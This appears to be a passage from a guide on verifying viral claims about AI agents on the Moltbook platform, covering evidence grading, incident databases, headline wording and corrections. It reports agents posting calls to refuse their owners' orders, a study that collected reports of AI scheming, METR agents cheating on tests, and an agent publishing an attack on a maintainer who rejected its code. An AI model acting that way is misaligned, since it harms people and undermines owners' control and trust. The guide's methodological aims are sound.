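Because the search was so imprecise, the readers go through all 6,000 matches, reading each distinct text once. They find 2,350 calls for refusal. Of these, 1,611 are copies of one text and the other 739 are all different, so there are 740 distinct texts.

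The 2,350 posts come from 310 accounts. Of those accounts, 190 posted only the repeated text, and all 190 list the same X handle as their owner. Another 85 accounts list 62 handles between them, and 35 are unclaimed. If each handle belongs to a different person, between 63 and 98 operators were involved, depending on who runs the unclaimed accounts. About 4,000 accounts posted that week, so 7.8% of them called for refusal. The share is 3.1% if the 190 accounts, which may have a single source, are removed from both counts. Only 21 accounts agreed to a joint action.

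The checker writes to all 63 owners, and two send logs. The first owner runs the account in the screenshot, and the model provider's records match five entries that the checker picked at random from that owner's log. The agent's persona file has an instruction to organise AI workers, but nobody asked for this particular post. The second owner sends a log without provider records. According to that log, the agent had only default files, read the first agent's post and replied that it would join. Neither agent refused anything, and together they carried out all 83 tasks their owners gave them that week.

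Moltbook had changed heartbeat.md the day before the week began, adding the line "Ask other agents what they would say no to." In the previous week, 30 accounts had made 90 calls for refusal. After the change, 120 accounts made 739 calls, not counting the 190 accounts that shared one handle. The new line is a plausible cause of the increase, and the second agent's model received it just before writing its reply. But the screenshot was also spreading on X, and owners who saw it may have told their agents to join in. To separate these explanations, the checker would have to run similar agents with each version of the file.

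| Claim | What the checker may report |
|---|---|
| Existence | The post is real, and so are 2,350 calls for refusal. |
| Authorship | Logs indicate that models wrote two of the posts, and a persona file set the subject of one. The rest are undetermined. |
| Prevalence | "Thousands of agents" is false. The search found 310 accounts, and there would be only about 710 if each of the 400 possible missed posts came from a different account. |
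| Cause | Undetermined. The new instruction and the publicity on X are both plausible. |
| Generalisation | There is no evidence that agents refused orders, on Moltbook or anywhere else. |

### What an incident database would do with it

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports about harm involving AI. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, its editors, Atherton and McGregor (2026), ask whether there was a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or a credible near miss, and adequate evidence. The invented claim does not meet the harm requirement, because no owner lost anything. At most, it would be an "issue", their term for a possible harm that has not yet occurred.

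They also rank sources, preferring court filings, official investigations and similar public documents, followed by independent reporting. They accept a first-hand social media post when it is the only direct evidence and somebody can preserve or corroborate it, but advise against screenshots of unknown origin. The website's screenshot would have failed this test until the checker found the original post.

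An entry in such a database does not confirm that a claim is true. Atherton and McGregor explain that their database records allegations without ruling on each one. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor consists of news articles from outside outlets, which the OECD does not endorse. A hoax that fooled a newspaper could therefore end up in the monitor.

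Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, tried to filter reports more strictly. For *Scheming in the wild*, they searched X for evidence of scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that its developers or users don't share. They also counted related behaviour, such as openly ignoring instructions. They collected 3,391,950 posts with screenshots or links to chats. One language model reduced these to 183,420, and a second scored each one out of 9. A score of at least 5 requires clear evidence and no equally plausible mundane explanation, and 895 posts reached it. Merging reports of the same event left 698 incidents, of which 516 scored exactly 5.

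The scoring model agreed with human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other, with a weighted kappa of 0.77 compared with 0.70. This agreement shows consistent judgement of how convincing a post looks, but neither the model nor the experts could see an operator's hidden instructions. The test used only 52 posts, which the researchers chose to include examples of each behaviour. In the full collection, 895 posts passed, or about 1 in 200. If the model had wrongly passed 0.3% of the posts it scored, about 550 of those 895 would be errors. The researchers acknowledge that some reports may not be authentic and suggest contacting the people who posted them when the use requires more certainty.

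### Matching the wording to the evidence

Atherton and McGregor use "allegedly" or "reportedly" for an unproven allegation. They state an event directly once the company involved admits it or a court establishes it. When people dispute whether AI produced something, Atherton and McGregor name whoever made the judgement. Reports about agent-only platforms can use a similar scale.

| Grade | Evidence | Strongest wording it permits |
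|---|---|---|
| 1 | A screenshot only | "A screenshot appears to show a Moltbook post" |
| 2 | The post itself, or an independent archived copy | "A post on the site said" |
| 3 | Timing or server records that rule out manual posting | "An automated account posted" |
| 4 | A checked log in which the model generates the text | "An agent wrote" |
| 5 | A complete, checked log, with persona and instruction files, in which nobody requests or suggests the behaviour | "An agent did this without being prompted" |
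| 6 | Controlled experiments that produce the behaviour repeatedly | "Agents using this model tend to do this under these conditions" |

Even at grade 5, the report should specify what nobody had prompted, because every agent runs on instructions of some kind. A grade applies only to the posts whose evidence supports it. In the invented case, the post in the screenshot reaches grade 4 but not grade 5, because the persona file supplied its subject. Most of the other 2,349 posts stay at grade 2. If nothing corroborates an operator's statement, the report can only attribute it, using "the operator says".

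Confessions need the same care. Peter Girnus confessed to faking a Moltbook post. Desmarais treated the confession as fact, while Complex wrote that Girnus "alleged" he had fooled people. In March, Schenk (2026) investigated a different viral story by Girnus in *Fact Check*, about owning eleven properties in the metaverse, and concluded that it was satire. Girnus had also posed as an OpenAI vice-president and as a director at the restaurant chain Tim Hortons. Desmarais's article calls him a product manager, but his website describes him as a security threat researcher. Schenk did not examine the Moltbook confession, and it may be true, but the evidence supports no wording stronger than "Girnus says".

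### Three headlines rewritten

The first headline below is part of the headline of Huamani's Fortune article. The second is from Business Today's *Moltbook hype unravels* (2026), and the third is from the invented case.

| Weak headline | Problem | Supported headline |
|---|---|---|
| "agents start their own religion and plot to overthrow humans" | Treats posts as plans and assumes that agents chose the content | Moltbook accounts post religious tenets and calls to overthrow humans |
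| "Viral posts were human-written, not AI, finds MIT Technology Review" | The article identifies one post as human-written | Human wrote Moltbook post shared by Karpathy, MIT Technology Review reports |
| "Thousands of agents are organising to refuse their owners' orders" | Counts keyword matches as agents and calls as refusals | About 300 Moltbook accounts, most listing one owner, urge agents to refuse orders |

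The Business Today headline is too sceptical because it generalises from one human-written post to all viral posts. That is as weak an inference as generalising from one startling post to all agents.

### What to disclose

A research paper about an agent-only platform should give readers the following information:

- Collection dates, including any gaps and the date of the last update to votes and comments.
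- Coverage, meaning the estimated share of posts and comments that the researchers saved, and how they estimated it.
- Exclusions, with the number of posts that each filter removed. Abolhasani and colleagues show their dataset shrinking from 290,251 posts to 84,451 and then 4,434. They warn that their results apply to active threads, not the whole site.
- Label accuracy, based on human readings of both flagged and unflagged posts.
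- The unit of analysis, which may be posts, accounts or operators.
- The versions of the instruction files that agents used, and the dates of any changes.
- What the researchers know about operators, prompts and models. Abolhasani and colleagues state that their data do not include the agents' prompts.

Whether a paper has a finding can depend on its unit of analysis. Cha and Kim found strong identity claims in 11.9% of posts about legal and regulatory news and 3.0% of ordinary posts. When they treated each post as independent, the P value was 0.0001. But one author had written 46% of the identity claims in the legal news posts, and when they allowed for repeated posts by the same author, the P value rose to 0.21.

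Readers who cite a paper should name its version. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia first posted their study on 9 February and revised it on 7 October, so the year alone does not identify which analysis a reader means.

Anyone who publishes a list of incidents needs to explain how they chose them. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 18 cases from its own tests. METR explains that it picked the most interesting ones after a quick review, and that it had found more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating, so readers know that the 18 cases don't measure how often agents cheat.

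A news report can be much shorter, but it should cover:

- Whether the reporter found the post, with a link to an archived copy.
- Who runs the account, how the reporter knows, and what that person might gain.
- What any number counts, and how many operators may be behind it.
- What the reporter could not check.

Trusting News' *As AI images flood the internet* advises journalists to explain how they verified something, because anyone can claim to have verified it. In the invented case, the reporter could write: "We found the post on Moltbook and archived it. The account's operator sent us a log, and we compared five entries with the model provider's records. We could not identify who runs 35 of the accounts."

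### The costs of being wrong in each direction

A report that amplifies a hoax gives free publicity to whoever staged it, such as someone selling a cryptocurrency or a messaging app. It can also lead officials to respond to something that never happened, and make readers doubt the next warning. Dismissing a real warning leaves people exposed to harm they could have prevented.

Suppose an editor has to run a warning as true or ignore it. If p is the probability that it is real, H is the cost of amplifying a hoax and D is the cost of dismissing a real warning, running it has the lower expected cost when:

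p > H / (H + D)

If dismissing a real warning is nine times as harmful as raising a false alarm, the threshold is 10%. But editors can investigate first and publish only what they have established. A 10% chance of serious danger is a good reason to call the operator and ask for logs, but it doesn't justify a headline that presents the danger as fact.

Earlier hoaxes should lower the editor's starting estimate that a new warning is real, but evidence about the new case can outweigh them. If nine in ten similar warnings were staged, the odds that the next one is real start at 1 to 9. Suppose the operator then supplies a log that checks out, and such a log is 20 times as likely if the warning is real as if it was staged. The odds become 20 to 9, or a probability of about 69%.

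Editors who dismiss every claim about agents could miss stories like one from February. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the Python plotting library matplotlib, describes rejecting a code change from an agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent's account then published an article attacking his character. This happened two weeks after Moltbook launched, when readers had just learned that people had staged some of its most famous screenshots.

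Shambaugh wrote that the agent had acted "autonomously" but also that nobody knew who owned it. Without seeing its instructions, he could not have ruled out that the owner had asked it to attack him. The owner later shared the agent's system prompt, which contains its standing instructions. Shaffer Shane and colleagues concluded that these were not explicitly designed to cause such an attack, and they gave the case 8 out of 9, the highest score in their collection. Some doubt remains because the owner may have shared an incomplete prompt. But the attack was public and harmful regardless of who had decided on it, so a reporter could have covered it immediately and left open whether the owner had requested it.

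Journalists disagree about how sceptical to be of AI companies. In The Objective's *Should journalism have an industry-wide ethics policy for covering artificial intelligence?* (2026), one interviewee argues for assuming that people in the industry believe their own predictions. The writer Ed Zitron answers that companies have an incentive to mislead. He also says the more he wants something to be true, the more sceptical he is. That habit would be equally useful to people who hope to debunk Moltbook and people who hope agents are becoming conscious.

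### Correcting a story

Atherton and McGregor tell editors to revise an incident's record when later reporting undermines its main premise, and to reclassify or remove the record if they can no longer support the claim that AI was involved. They also ask editors to correct errors openly.

Suppose provider records later show that the second operator in the invented case had deleted from the log a message telling the agent to join the protest. The reporter should put a correction at the top of the article: "An earlier version of this article said that nobody had asked the second agent to join. Records from the model's provider show that its operator told it to. The numbers of posts and accounts have not changed." The reporter should also fix the headline if it repeated the error, and contact outlets that copied the story.

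When researchers find a mistake, they have to redo every analysis that depends on it and list what changed between versions. Cha and Kim had planned to compare posts about AI events with posts about general news, but fewer than 15% of the posts their keywords selected for the second group were about general news. On 6 May they replaced that group with 300 randomly chosen posts, and published a log of their departures from the original plan.

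New information often fails to reach people who saw the first version. Huamani's report included Andrej Karpathy's change of mind about Moltbook, but Business Today's article of 8 February quoted only his enthusiastic first reaction, so its readers would have thought he still held that view. Shambaugh reduced this problem by linking to his three follow-up posts, including "The Operator Came Forward", at the top of his original post.

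Some claims need a follow-up even if nobody has found an error. A speaker in the Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026* (2026) said that journalists often report predictions about AI without checking later whether they came true. The agents' strike that Scott Alexander described was set for 1 March, so a reporter could have asked the three agents' operators on 2 March whether their agents had stopped work.
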